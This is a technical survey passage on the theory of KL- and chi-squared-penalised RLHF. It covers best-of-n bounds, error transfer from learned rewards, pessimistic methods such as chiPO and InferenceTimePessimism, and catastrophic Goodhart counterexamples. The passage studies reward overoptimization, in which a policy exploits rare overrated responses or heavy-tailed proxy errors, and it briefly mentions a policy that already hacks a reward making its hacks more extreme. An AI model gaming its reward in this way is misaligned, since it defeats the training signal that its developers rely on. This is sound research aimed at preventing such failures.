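*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the number of possible responses is finite, the KL formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If the reference gives two answers with equal probability, the true KL never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper also shows that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore accurate for long responses, which are individually very unlikely, but can be far too high for one-word answers.

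For n = 8,192, the formulas give a KL divergence of 8.0 nats and a χ² of about 4,100. The table compares this policy with others at the same KL. The last column gives the highest possible probability, under each policy, of a disaster that the reference causes once in a million responses.

| Policy, 8.0 nats from the reference | Largest weight | χ² | Highest probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
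| Reference filtered to its best-scoring 1 in 3,000 responses | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Best of 8,192 | 8,192 | 4,100 | 0.8% |
| Tilted reference, with a Gaussian proxy | No limit | 9 million | 23% |
| Any policy | No limit | No limit | 63% |

The last row includes policies whose divergence comes mostly from a few responses, like the earlier one with a KL of 5 nats and a χ² of at least 10²¹⁵. Readers can't tell which row applies from "8 nats" alone, so developers also need to report how they trained the policy.

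Researchers sometimes treat best-of-n as a substitute for the KL-penalised optimum. Mroueh proves a bound on the KL between best-of-n and this optimum for a matching budget, and for a fixed β the bound shrinks as the budget grows. But for a reward with a range of 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is more than 9,000 nats, which is too large to show that the policies are close at the penalty strengths considered here.

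### Faster learning under a KL penalty

KL penalties also have a proven statistical advantage when r̂ is an estimate of the true reward r. If the two differ by at most ε on every response, a policy that picks the response with the highest r̂ can lose up to 2ε of true reward.

With a penalty, the policy trained on r̂ differs from the ideal one, trained on r, only by a tilt of r̂ − r. Since r̂ − r has a range of at most 2ε, *PoEM* (2026) uses Hoeffding's lemma to bound the KL between the two policies by ε²/(2β²). By the identity for the optimum, the trained policy then scores at most ε²/(2β) below the ideal one on the penalised objective with the true reward. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this loss is at most 0.0125, compared with 0.1 for the unpenalised policy on its own objective. Estimation errors usually shrink as one over the square root of the number of labels. The bound with a penalty depends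 on the squared error, so twice as many labels halve it, while halving the bound without a penalty takes four times as many.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to prove this faster rate for learning from rewards or preferences, along with a matching lower bound. They assume that:

- rewards are bounded and the true reward belongs to a known class of functions;
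- a small average error on the reference's outputs implies a small error on every response;
- the learner can compute the tilted policy exactly and collect new labels in a second stage.

Later work relaxes the second assumption. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves the fast rate when the data cover only the ideal policy's responses, provided the learner uses pessimistic estimates, which lower the estimated reward where data are scarce.

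*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di et al., 2026) determines how quickly the loss falls as labels are added, for data from the reference policy with S prompts and A possible responses. With n labels, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss is S·A·C/(βn) under a strong penalty and √(S·A·C/n) under a weak one, where C is the largest weight of the ideal policy. C is at most e^(R/β), so a stronger penalty also reduces the coverage that the data need. However, the learner estimates every response's reward separately, so the loss depends on S·A, which is far too large in language models for the formula to give a usable sample size.

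Foster and colleagues call C the coverage coefficient, as papers in this area often do. C is the exponential of D_∞ rather than the average weight, 1 + χ². *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) instead measures the tilted policy's coverage with χ².

The two regimes meet where the loss equals β. At β = 0.1, the fast rate helps only once the loss is below 0.1. From there, reducing the loss to 0.01 takes 10 times as many labels instead of 100. Liu finds the same pattern for tasks with many steps, where the number of samples is proportional to 1/(ε·max{ε, β}) for a loss of ε. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that there are also two regimes for a learner that chooses its own actions over T rounds. Its total loss grows as a power of log T under a strong penalty and as √T under a weak one.

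These theorems imply a guarantee about true performance because their objective contains the true reward. The ideal policy scores at least as high as the reference, so a policy that scores at most ε below the ideal satisfies

J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) + β·KL(π‖π_ref) − ε.

True performance is then at most ε below the reference's. This guarantee requires labels that equal the true reward apart from random noise, so it does not apply if annotators are systematically wrong.

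A policy can also have low true performance despite a small loss on the penalised objective. Suppose the only correct answer has a reference probability of 10⁻⁹. The ideal policy at β = 0.1 gives that answer 0.002% of the time, so a learner could have no loss and still fail almost always. Ji, Zhao and their colleagues point out that the amount of data required for the unpenalised reward still grows as 1/ε², even when training uses a KL penalty.

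Kang proposes measuring instead how much true reward is lost by always giving the response that the learned reward ranks highest. He proves that this loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons sampled from the reference. The proof assumes that, under every reward function the learner considers, the best response to each prompt beats all others by a fixed margin. Always picking the top response also removes the cap on the weights, so the result concerns how well the reward model has learned rather than how far the policy has moved from the reference.

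### The same analysis for other divergences

The advantage comes from the curvature of the penalty, so other divergences can provide it too. A penalty that averages f(w) under the reference has curvature f″(w). For KL, f(w) = w·log w, so the curvature is 1/w, which approaches zero as the weight w grows. *Towards a Sharp Analysis* proves that if the curvature stays above a positive constant, as it does for χ², the fast rate holds without pessimism or coverage of the ideal policy.

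Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the fast rates to learning from preferences collected during training. They prove that over T rounds, one algorithm's total loss is proportional to log T and another's final loss is proportional to 1/T. They assume that the reference gives every response some probability, that the set of candidate reward functions is finite and includes the true one, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. They also require the penalty to have an optimum with a simple closed form, which excludes pure χ² but includes χ² plus KL, the combination that Huang, Zhan and colleagues recommend.

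The choice of divergence changes a constant in the bounds that measures how sensitive the log weight is to an error in the reward. This sensitivity is 1 for KL. For χ² plus KL, it is 1/(1 + 2w) at weight w, so a reward error changes the log weight of a response with a weight of 100 about 200 times less than under KL. For a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), the sensitivity is w.

In simulations with 10 actions, Wu and colleagues found smaller losses with χ² plus KL than with KL alone, but they measured each policy's loss against the optimum of its own penalised objective. A stronger penalty keeps that optimum closer to the reference and leaves less to learn, so the policy with the smaller loss may not have earned more true reward.

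### How much KL the preference data can support

These learning rates hold for a given β. Aouad and colleagues study how far a policy can usefully move from the reference when its reward information comes from M pairwise comparisons.

Their model has a fixed collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, independently of everything else. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The reference picks a relevant response without any information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy sees the comparisons and picks a relevant response, subject to a KL budget of K nats. Its gain in true reward is then at most

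σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof combines two limits. One is that the gain is at most σ√(2K), which follows from the argument for rewards without a known range because rewards are Gaussian under the reference policy.

The limit from the data starts with the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Rewards are independent, so the comparisons provide no information about any other response, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain is therefore at most E[G], where G is the highest value of r_i − μ among the relevant responses that appear in a comparison, or zero if that is higher. For any t > 0, the exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so

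e^(t·E[G]) ≤ E[e^(tG)] ≤ 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second uses the fact that, on average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[G] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and t = √(2·log(1 + 2pM))/σ makes the right side σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). The proof does not depend on how anyone fits the proxy, and it holds for noisy comparisons as well.

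The two limits are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM), so the KL budget should grow as log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the budget is 8.7 nats and the gain is at most 4.2σ. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise the budget by only 2.3 nats.

The rule predicts how the budget grows more reliably than how large it is. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can achieve a gain of the same form, but with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM) and a smaller constant. In the example, log(p√(2M)) is 2.0 nats, so the theory doesn't determine where between 2.0 and 8.7 nats additional KL stops being useful. In their experiments, where a large reward model supplied the true reward, the best gain grew roughly as √(log M).

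The theorem does not show that exceeding the budget does harm. In the construction that achieves the gain, the proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so a larger budget never reduces it, and the gain levels off. Overoptimization requires a proxy that gives too much reward to some responses that the optimizer can find. The upper bound allows for such proxies but does not specify when they cause a decline.

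The assumption of independent rewards is also unrealistic. Developers train reward models because comparisons of some responses should help predict the rewards of others. In the mathematical model, learning that one polite answer is good provides no information about a slightly reworded one, and p only crudely represents how far comparisons carry over between prompts. If a reward model generalises well, the data could support a larger budget than the rule gives. The mathematical model also assumes that nobody chooses new comparisons based on earlier ones, so it does not cover developers who collect fresh labels on the trained policy's outputs.

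## Guarantees when the reward is learned from the reference policy's outputs

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists when it is safe to optimize a learned reward among the field's most important open problems. Existing theorems assume either that the learned reward has a small average error on the reference policy's outputs or that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward, and both kinds depend on the χ² divergence.

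### How error carries over to the trained policy

Let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the reward model's error on a response, and let ε² = E_ref[e²] be its mean squared error on the reference's outputs. Importance weights turn an average under the trained policy into one under the reference, and Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

E_π[e] = E_ref[w·e] ≤ √(E_ref[w²]·E_ref[e²]) = √((1 + χ²)·ε²).

The same holds for −e, which gives Tang and colleagues' bound on the gap between proxy and true performance. Equality requires the error on each response to be proportional to its weight, so the reward model must most overrate the responses that training has made much more likely. Optimization pushes towards this pattern because it favours high-scoring responses, including those that score high by mistake.

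An error that is the same on every response does no harm, and comparing gains instead of levels removes it:

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = E_ref[(w − 1)·e] ≤ √(χ²·Var_ref(e)).

This version shrinks to zero as the trained policy approaches the reference. It also suits preference data, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Huang, Zhan and colleagues state their version of the lemma for these differences.

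A limit on KL gives a much weaker guarantee than the same limit on D_2. Suppose the reward model is exact except on a set of responses that the reference produces once in 10,000 times, and that it overrates these by 1. Then ε, the root-mean-square error under the reference, is 0.01. If D_2 is 1 nat, the average error under the trained policy is at most 0.016. If the developer knows only that KL is 1 nat, the trained policy could produce those responses 16% of the time, which would make the average error 0.16.

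The prompts can shift as well as the responses. Tang and colleagues bound the factor √(1 + χ²) by the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. If coding questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but half of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is about 5, even if the policy hasn't changed. The policy factor is the largest value of √(E_ref[w²]) on any single prompt, so a large change in the policy's responses to one rare prompt is enough to make the bound too loose to be useful.

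### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The error ε has a meaning only if the proxy and the true reward share a scale, which average speed and commuting time do not. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the two have some positive correlation ρ on the reference's outputs. Measuring each gain over the reference in standard deviations of that reward under the reference, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·(proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

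The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, giving Z̃ (the proxy) and Z (the true reward). The combination Z̃ − ρZ has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the reference, so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average under the trained policy is at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). That average equals the proxy gain minus ρ times the true gain, and rearranging gives the theorem. The theorem assumes that the trained policy never does anything the reference never does. In tasks with many steps, χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures.

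A weaker correlation does not give a better guarantee, despite the factor 1/ρ, because the proxy gain is at most √χ². The guaranteed gain is therefore at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ, which decreases as ρ decreases. The right side of the theorem is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises it cannot perform worse than the reference.

Best-of-n sampling illustrates how the guarantee changes as a policy diverges from the reference. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed on the reference's outputs and ρ = 0.9. The proxy gain is then the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes is at most √(2 log n). The χ² divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

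| n | KL, in nats | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Exact worst case | True gain if the two rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 2.07 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.34 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 2.11 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.83 | −2.3 | −2.2 | 2.54 |

The guaranteed gain peaks at 0.71 around n = 9 and reaches zero just below n = 60. With a correlation of 0.99, it would stay positive until n is slightly above 1,000, where the KL divergence is 6 nats. With a correlation of 0.5, it never exceeds 0.14 and reaches zero by n = 6. It eventually reaches zero for every correlation below 1, because the proxy gain grows roughly as √(2 log n) while √χ² grows as √(n/2).

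The column of exact worst cases comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy and find the one under which the trained policy does worst. With g for the proxy gain, its true gain is

ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − g²).

The formula follows from splitting the true reward into ρ times the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy's total change, measured by χ², splits in the same way. A part of size g² raises the proxy, and in the worst case all of the rest lowers the remainder. At small n, the formula gives a somewhat larger gain than the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, but both gains reach zero when g² = (1 − ρ²)·χ².

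A tighter proof could not guarantee improvement over the reference at n = 64, because a true reward can have a correlation of 0.9 with the proxy and still be lower on average under best-of-64. This true reward rises with the proxy over roughly the lowest 95% of responses, ranked by proxy reward, then falls, and drops below the reference's average in about the top 1%. Best-of-64 returns mostly responses from the top few percent. If the two rewards are instead jointly normal with the same correlation, the true gain keeps rising as n grows.

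Beyond the distance where the guarantee holds, a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the true reward no longer rules out a loss, but this is not evidence that performance has fallen. Developers who want to move further from the reference policy need different information, such as true rewards for the responses that score in the proxy's top 1%. A random sample of 100 labelled outputs would contain about one of these. Without such information, no policy at any distance has a worst-case gain above 0.81 standard deviations, assuming a normally distributed proxy and a correlation of 0.9.

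The theorem can also fail to certify an obvious improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both the true and proxy rewards, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a positive gain for any policy. In one version, two thirds of the prompts have a good answer worth +1 and a bad one worth −1, and the reference gives each half the time. On the remaining prompts, the true reward is always 0. The proxy gives +1 to the good answer, 0 to the bad one and −1 to everything on the remaining prompts, so its correlation with the true reward is 0.5. Always giving the good answer raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the theorem's lower bound on the gain is −0.60.

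Most of the disagreement in this example is between prompts, and a policy that writes a single response cannot change which prompts it receives. If we subtract from each reward its average for each prompt under the reference policy, every gain stays the same and the correlation rises to 1, which makes the guarantee exact. It therefore makes sense to measure the correlation within prompts for chat models.

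### A limit for every algorithm, and pessimism

The results so far certify a policy that someone has already chosen. A learner also has to choose one, using the reward model and the reference policy but not the true reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how well any algorithm can do this. Their benchmark is a comparator policy π*, which is any policy that one would like to match. For every algorithm, and every coverage coefficient C of at least 16 that some policy attains, they find a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε and a comparator with coverage at most C, such that

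J(π*) − J(π) ≥ ¼·√(C·ε²).

More computation does not help, because the algorithm lacks information about the true reward. For example, suppose the reference produces each of two sets of responses, A and B, with probability 1/C, and the reward model gives every response a score of zero. The true reward is √(C·ε²) on one of the two sets and zero everywhere else. The reward model's error is ε in either case, so the algorithm has no basis for favouring either set. It must give at least one of them a probability of ½ or less. If that set has the nonzero reward, the algorithm falls at least ½·√(C·ε²) short of a policy that always answers from it. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

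A learner that only maximises the proxy can do far worse than this limit. The error-transfer bound guarantees that its shortfall is at most ε√C(π*) + ε√C(π), where C(π) = 1 + χ² is the coverage coefficient of a policy π. The second term depends on the policy the learner picks, and it can be very large if that policy exploits a rare, overrated response.

The remedy in the theory of reinforcement learning from fixed data is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest true performance that the data allow. Here the learner would maximise Ĵ(π) − ε√C(π). The policy it picks then satisfies

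J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − ε√C(π) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε√C(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2ε√C(π*).

The first and last steps use the error-transfer bound, and the middle step holds because the learner chose π over π*. The result is within a factor of eight of the lower bound. It depends only on how well the reference covers the comparator, which is called single-policy coverage (or concentrability). Guarantees for learners without pessimism usually require the reference to cover every policy the learner might pick.

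The inequality holds for all comparators at once. If ε is 0.01, the learner is at most 0.2 worse than any policy with a coverage coefficient of 100. It is at most 0.02 worse than the reference itself, whose coefficient is 1.

A χ² penalty of fixed strength has a similar effect, since ε√C ≤ βC + ε²/(4β) for every β > 0. A learner that maximises Ĵ(π) − β·C(π) falls short of the comparator by at most

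ε√C(π*) + β·C(π*) + ε²/(4β).

The middle term is the loss from caution, and the last is the loss from overoptimization. With β = ε/(2√C(π*)), the total is again 2ε√C(π*). A KL penalty gives no such guarantee in general, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct an example with only four responses in which it fails.

### χ²-preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn this idea into a training method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), by modifying Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that needs no separate reward model. At the optimum under a KL penalty, each response's reward equals β·log w plus a constant for the prompt, so any policy's weights imply a reward function. DPO adjusts the policy until the implied rewards predict the annotators' choices. χPO replaces log w with w + log w and clips the implied difference in reward between two responses.

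The new expression, called the link function, comes from penalising χ² and KL together. If χ² is defined with a factor of ½, the combined penalty is the average of ½(w − 1)² + w·log w under the reference. The slope of this function is w + log w. At the optimum, β times the slope must equal the reward up to a constant, since otherwise moving probability between two responses would raise the score. A χ² penalty alone can give low-scoring responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards then can't be recovered from their weights. Adding any positive amount of KL prevents this, and the guarantee is the same for any amount up to the full β.

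If rewards lie between 0 and R, the link function also caps the weights. Weights average 1 under the reference, so at least one response has a weight of 1 or less, and its link value is at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so no link value exceeds 1 + R/β, and neither does any weight. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 11, compared with about 22,000 under a KL penalty. At that β, an extra 0.1 of reward raises a weight of 1 to 1.6 and a weight of 10 to 10.9, whereas under KL it multiplies every weight by 2.7.

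Since 1 + χ² never exceeds the largest weight, the reward model's error grows by a factor of at most √11, about 3.3, at χPO's exact optimum. Under KL with the same β, χ² can reach 5,500, so the factor can reach about 74. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the same β penalizes divergence more strongly when it multiplies χ² as well as KL.

For n comparisons and the best choice of β, the shortfall of χPO is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

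V·e^(2R)·√(C(π*)·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here Π is the set of policies that the model can represent and V bounds the implied differences in reward. The theorem assumes that:

- annotators compare pairs of responses that both come from the reference policy;
- their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R, where R is at least 1;
- Π contains the exact optimum of the penalised objective under the true reward;
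- no policy in Π implies reward differences larger than V.

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to the comparator's coverage coefficient, however badly the reference covers other policies. The guarantee for DPO, by contrast, depends on the worst-covered policy in Π. The proportionality only describes how the error scales, because the constants are far too large to give a usable sample size. The factor e^(2R) is 7.4 for R = 1 but 22,000 for R = 5. It appears because a response that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, so comparisons give little information about whether it is better by 5 or by 6. Huang, Zhan and colleagues note that all earlier guarantees under the Bradley–Terry model have a similar factor. The log|Π| term is also too large. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, it can be as high as 11 billion, far more than the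 number of comparisons in any preference dataset.

A guarantee that depends only on single-policy coverage requires the assumption that preferences come from a reward function. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for general preferences, which may be cyclic. For this case they offer a version of χPO that uses self-play and needs a stronger form of coverage.

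A learner can use a KL penalty and still need only single-policy coverage. The pessimistic learner in *Towards a Sharp Analysis* uses one and needs data only in proportion to the coverage of the ideal policy, a dependence that no learner can avoid. But this guarantee is for the KL-penalised objective, whereas the χPO theorem is for true performance.

### Why best-of-n gets worse, and InferenceTimePessimism

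Huang, Block and colleagues apply the same analysis to methods that leave the model unchanged and select among its responses. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the shortfall of best-of-n by

C(π*)/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term reflects the chance that none of the n responses is as good as the comparator's. The second comes from the error-transfer bound, because 1 + χ² is at most n. As n grows, the first term falls and the second rises without limit. At the best n, their total is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the pessimistic learner's shortfall is proportional to ε. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 therefore improves best-of-n's guarantee by a factor of only 100.

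They also prove that the weakness is in best-of-n itself and not in the analysis. In some cases, best-of-n loses about √(n·ε²) even though the reference covers a good policy well. In the earlier example, the reference produces a response from the overrated set once in 10,000 times, and the reward model gives it the top score although it is worthless. Best-of-100 returns such a response 1% of the time, best-of-10,000 63% and best-of-100,000 almost always. Because n controls both how widely the method searches and how far it moves from the reference, a developer cannot widen the search without moving further away.

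Best-of-n does better when the comparator's largest weight is small, not just its average weight. If no weight exceeds C_∞, an n slightly above C_∞ gives a shortfall of about √(C_∞·ε²), again ignoring logarithmic factors. For tasks where answers are either right or wrong, one ideal policy is the reference filtered to correct answers. It gives every correct answer the same weight, so its largest and average weights are equal, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the limit for any algorithm.

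Huang, Block and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which uses a separate parameter β to control the distance from the reference. It samples from the exact optimum of the χ²-penalised objective, where each response has the weight

w(y) = max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β}.

Responses that score below the threshold λ never appear, and above it the weight grows linearly with the score. The algorithm runs in three steps:

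1. It draws N responses from the reference and chooses λ so that their weights average 1.
2. It goes through a second set of N draws and accepts each with probability w/M, where M is the weight of a response with the highest possible score.
3. It returns the first accepted response or, if it accepts none, one further draw from the reference.

The largest weight is again at most 1 + R/β, which is also roughly the number of draws needed for one acceptance. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 11 draws, whereas sampling from the KL-penalised optimum in the same way could take 22,000.

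The guarantee has the same three terms as the χ²-penalised learner's, up to constants, and it holds for every sufficiently large N. In the example with the overrated set, InferenceTimePessimism at β = 0.1 returns a worthless response at most about 0.1% of the time, however many responses it draws. Performance that starts above the guaranteed level can still decline as N grows, but not below that level. Huang, Block and colleagues also show that in some cases any algorithm that matches their lower bound needs on the order of 1/ε draws, so fully exploiting a more accurate reward model takes more computation.

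Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that pessimism is often too cautious, and that the right amount depends on how the proxy scores are distributed on a given prompt. When very few responses score near the maximum, linear weights barely favour them, and best-of-n or exponential weights find better responses. Hsu, Lei and Chen recommend pessimism when many responses score near the maximum. Their method estimates the shape of the tail for each prompt and uses it to choose a penalty between KL and χ².

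Suppose scores between 0 and 1 average 0.09 and rarely exceed 0.3. Weighting each response in proportion to its score raises the average only to 0.17. However, the pessimistic rule as written has no threshold. With a threshold, a smaller β makes the rule more selective, so part of the excess caution comes from leaving the threshold out.

### Unknown quantities and rare behaviour

To use any of these guarantees, a developer needs numbers that are hard to obtain. Tang and colleagues point out that a reward model's mean squared error typically can't be computed from pairwise preferences, because it is defined by the true reward. Estimating a correlation also requires true rewards for a sample of outputs. If 100 labelled outputs show a correlation of 0.9, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.85 to 0.93. For best-of-32 with a normally distributed proxy, the guaranteed gain is 0.05 at the lower end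 of that interval and 0.70 at the upper end.

More labels narrow the interval, but a random sample can still miss rare errors completely, as in the rare-response example. It can also miss the few large weights that determine χ². Methods that cap the weights by construction don't require an estimate of χ². Best-of-n caps them this way, and so does InferenceTimePessimism, apart from sampling error. A network trained with χPO only approximates the capped optimum.

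The best β depends on the reward model's error and on the comparator's coverage, and developers usually know neither. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that a single β works for all comparators in χPO, but they know of no way to find it from data. Developers can instead set β in proportion to 1/√n, but the shortfall then grows with the coverage coefficient rather than its square root, which makes the bound ten times as large for a comparator with a coefficient of 100. In the three-term bound for the χ²-penalised learner, a β that is ten times too large or too small only about triples the total.

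A limit on χ², like a quantilizer's cap, also rules out useful behaviour that the reference rarely shows. Raising the probability of a behaviour from p to q requires 1 + χ² to be at least q²/p. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that solves it half the time must have a 1 + χ² of at least 250,000. The error-transfer factor is then at least 500, so keeping the average error below 0.1 requires the reward model's error on the reference's outputs to be at most 0.0002. The lower bound of Huang, Block and colleagues implies that a better algorithm cannot remove this requirement in the worst case.

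One option is to move in small steps and replace the reference policy after each one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this helps optimization. In their example, the initial policy gives an optimal response at least one time in six and is trained using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a KL penalty towards that fixed initial policy. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of an optimal response first becomes exponentially small, and training stalls. Their alternative repeatedly resets the reference to the latest policy, so each step can have a strong penalty while the policy can still move far from where it started.

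Their theorems assume that training uses the true reward, which is possible when a program checks the answers. With a learned reward, resetting the reference policy does not change which outputs were labeled. The reward model's accuracy still comes from the original policy's outputs, so the relevant χ² divergence is still measured from that policy.

Collecting new labels before each step gives a much tighter bound than relying on labels from the original policy alone. Suppose a policy takes 20 steps, none of which more than doubles the probability of any response. By the end, a response could be about a million times as likely as it was at the start. With labels from the original policy alone, the true gain could differ from the proxy gain by up to about 1,000ε. Now suppose annotators label fresh outputs before every step, and each new reward model has an error of at most ε on them. Because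 no probability more than doubles in a step, the χ² divergence from the policy just labelled is at most 1. Each step therefore adds at most ε to the difference, for a total of at most 20ε. This requires 20 rounds of labelling.

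## Constructed cases in which a KL penalty fails

Most of the theorems so far put a limit on how badly a policy can do, but they leave open whether a KL penalty ever fails that badly. Researchers have constructed cases in which it fails for one of four reasons: extreme errors in the proxy, a response missing from the preference data, a reference that only imitates the trusted policy, or the path that training takes.

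### Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It calls a quantity heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward level and any KL bound above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a KL divergence from the reference below that bound.

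The proof takes all responses whose proxy reward exceeds t and raises their total probability from F̄(t) to p, multiplying each response's probability by the same factor. This increases expected proxy reward by roughly p·t or more and adds at most about p·log(1/F̄(t)) nats of KL divergence. The KL divergence per unit of reward gained is therefore at most about log(1/F̄(t))/t. As t grows, this ratio increases for a Gaussian tail, stays constant for an exponential tail, and falls to zero for a heavy tail. With a heavy tail, setting p = c/t for a constant c therefore keeps the gain fixed while a large t makes the KL divergence negligible.

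Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. The last column of the table applies the earlier bound σ√(2KL) to a true reward that is Gaussian under the reference policy with standard deviation 1.

| Threshold t | New probability p | Gain in proxy reward | KL, in nats | χ² | Largest change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 1 million | 0.20 |
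| 10⁶ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million | 0.02 |
| 10⁸ | 0.00001% | 15 | 0.000004 | 10 billion | 0.003 |

Nearly all of the gain in measured reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, because these policies do about as well as the reference, and the failure is only that optimization doesn't improve on it. No value of β rules these policies out, because the average of e^(r̂/β) under the reference is infinite and the penalised objective therefore has no maximum.

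The result also applies to language models if the reward depends only on the finished text. One can reweight whole responses as in the proof, then compute the probability of each next token from the reweighted distribution.

Such a policy may be hard to find through training. In the second row of the table, the reference produces a response above the threshold once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so the sampled responses that a training run learns from would never include one. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog version of the argument, objected that any extreme rewards that influenced training would stand out as outliers. The reply conceded that detection would be possible but difficult, and its main concern was future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect.

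Kwa and colleagues also note that these policies are only one family among many that score well. With a fixed β, they think training would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL, in which case the true reward could rise too. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL budget. They argue informally that a policy that already hacks the reward occasionally can then raise its score by making the hacks more extreme, and can free up KL for this by giving up some quality in its ordinary responses.

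### Light tails, independence and bounded rewards

The same paper proves an opposite result. If the true reward and the error are independent, both have light tails and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. When the tails are light enough for an optimum to exist at every β, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r̂/β), up to normalization. This splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. Because the two are independent, the error's factor doesn't change the distribution of the true reward, so as β falls the true reward rises exactly as it would with a perfect proxy. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the optimal policy 10 nats from the reference gains 3.2 in true reward and the same amount in error.

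Independence between the proxy's error and the true reward is a strong assumption, and a KL penalty can fail without it even when the proxy is correct on average at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is a standard Gaussian, and the proxy has a Gaussian error with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 but is otherwise exact. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so the expected true reward approaches a finite limit as the proxy score increases. They give this limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. They suggest that dependence between the error and the true reward explains why experiments find overoptimization even though the open reward models they tested seem to have light tails.

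Catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur when the proxy reward is bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and R, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in proxy reward to R√(KL/2), which goes to zero as the KL does. A language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards always have a maximum. The catastrophic Goodhart theorem therefore matters in practice only if that maximum is very large and the reward distribution looks heavy-tailed below it.

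Clipping the reward has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits have heavy tails. If its rewards are clipped, the agent has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

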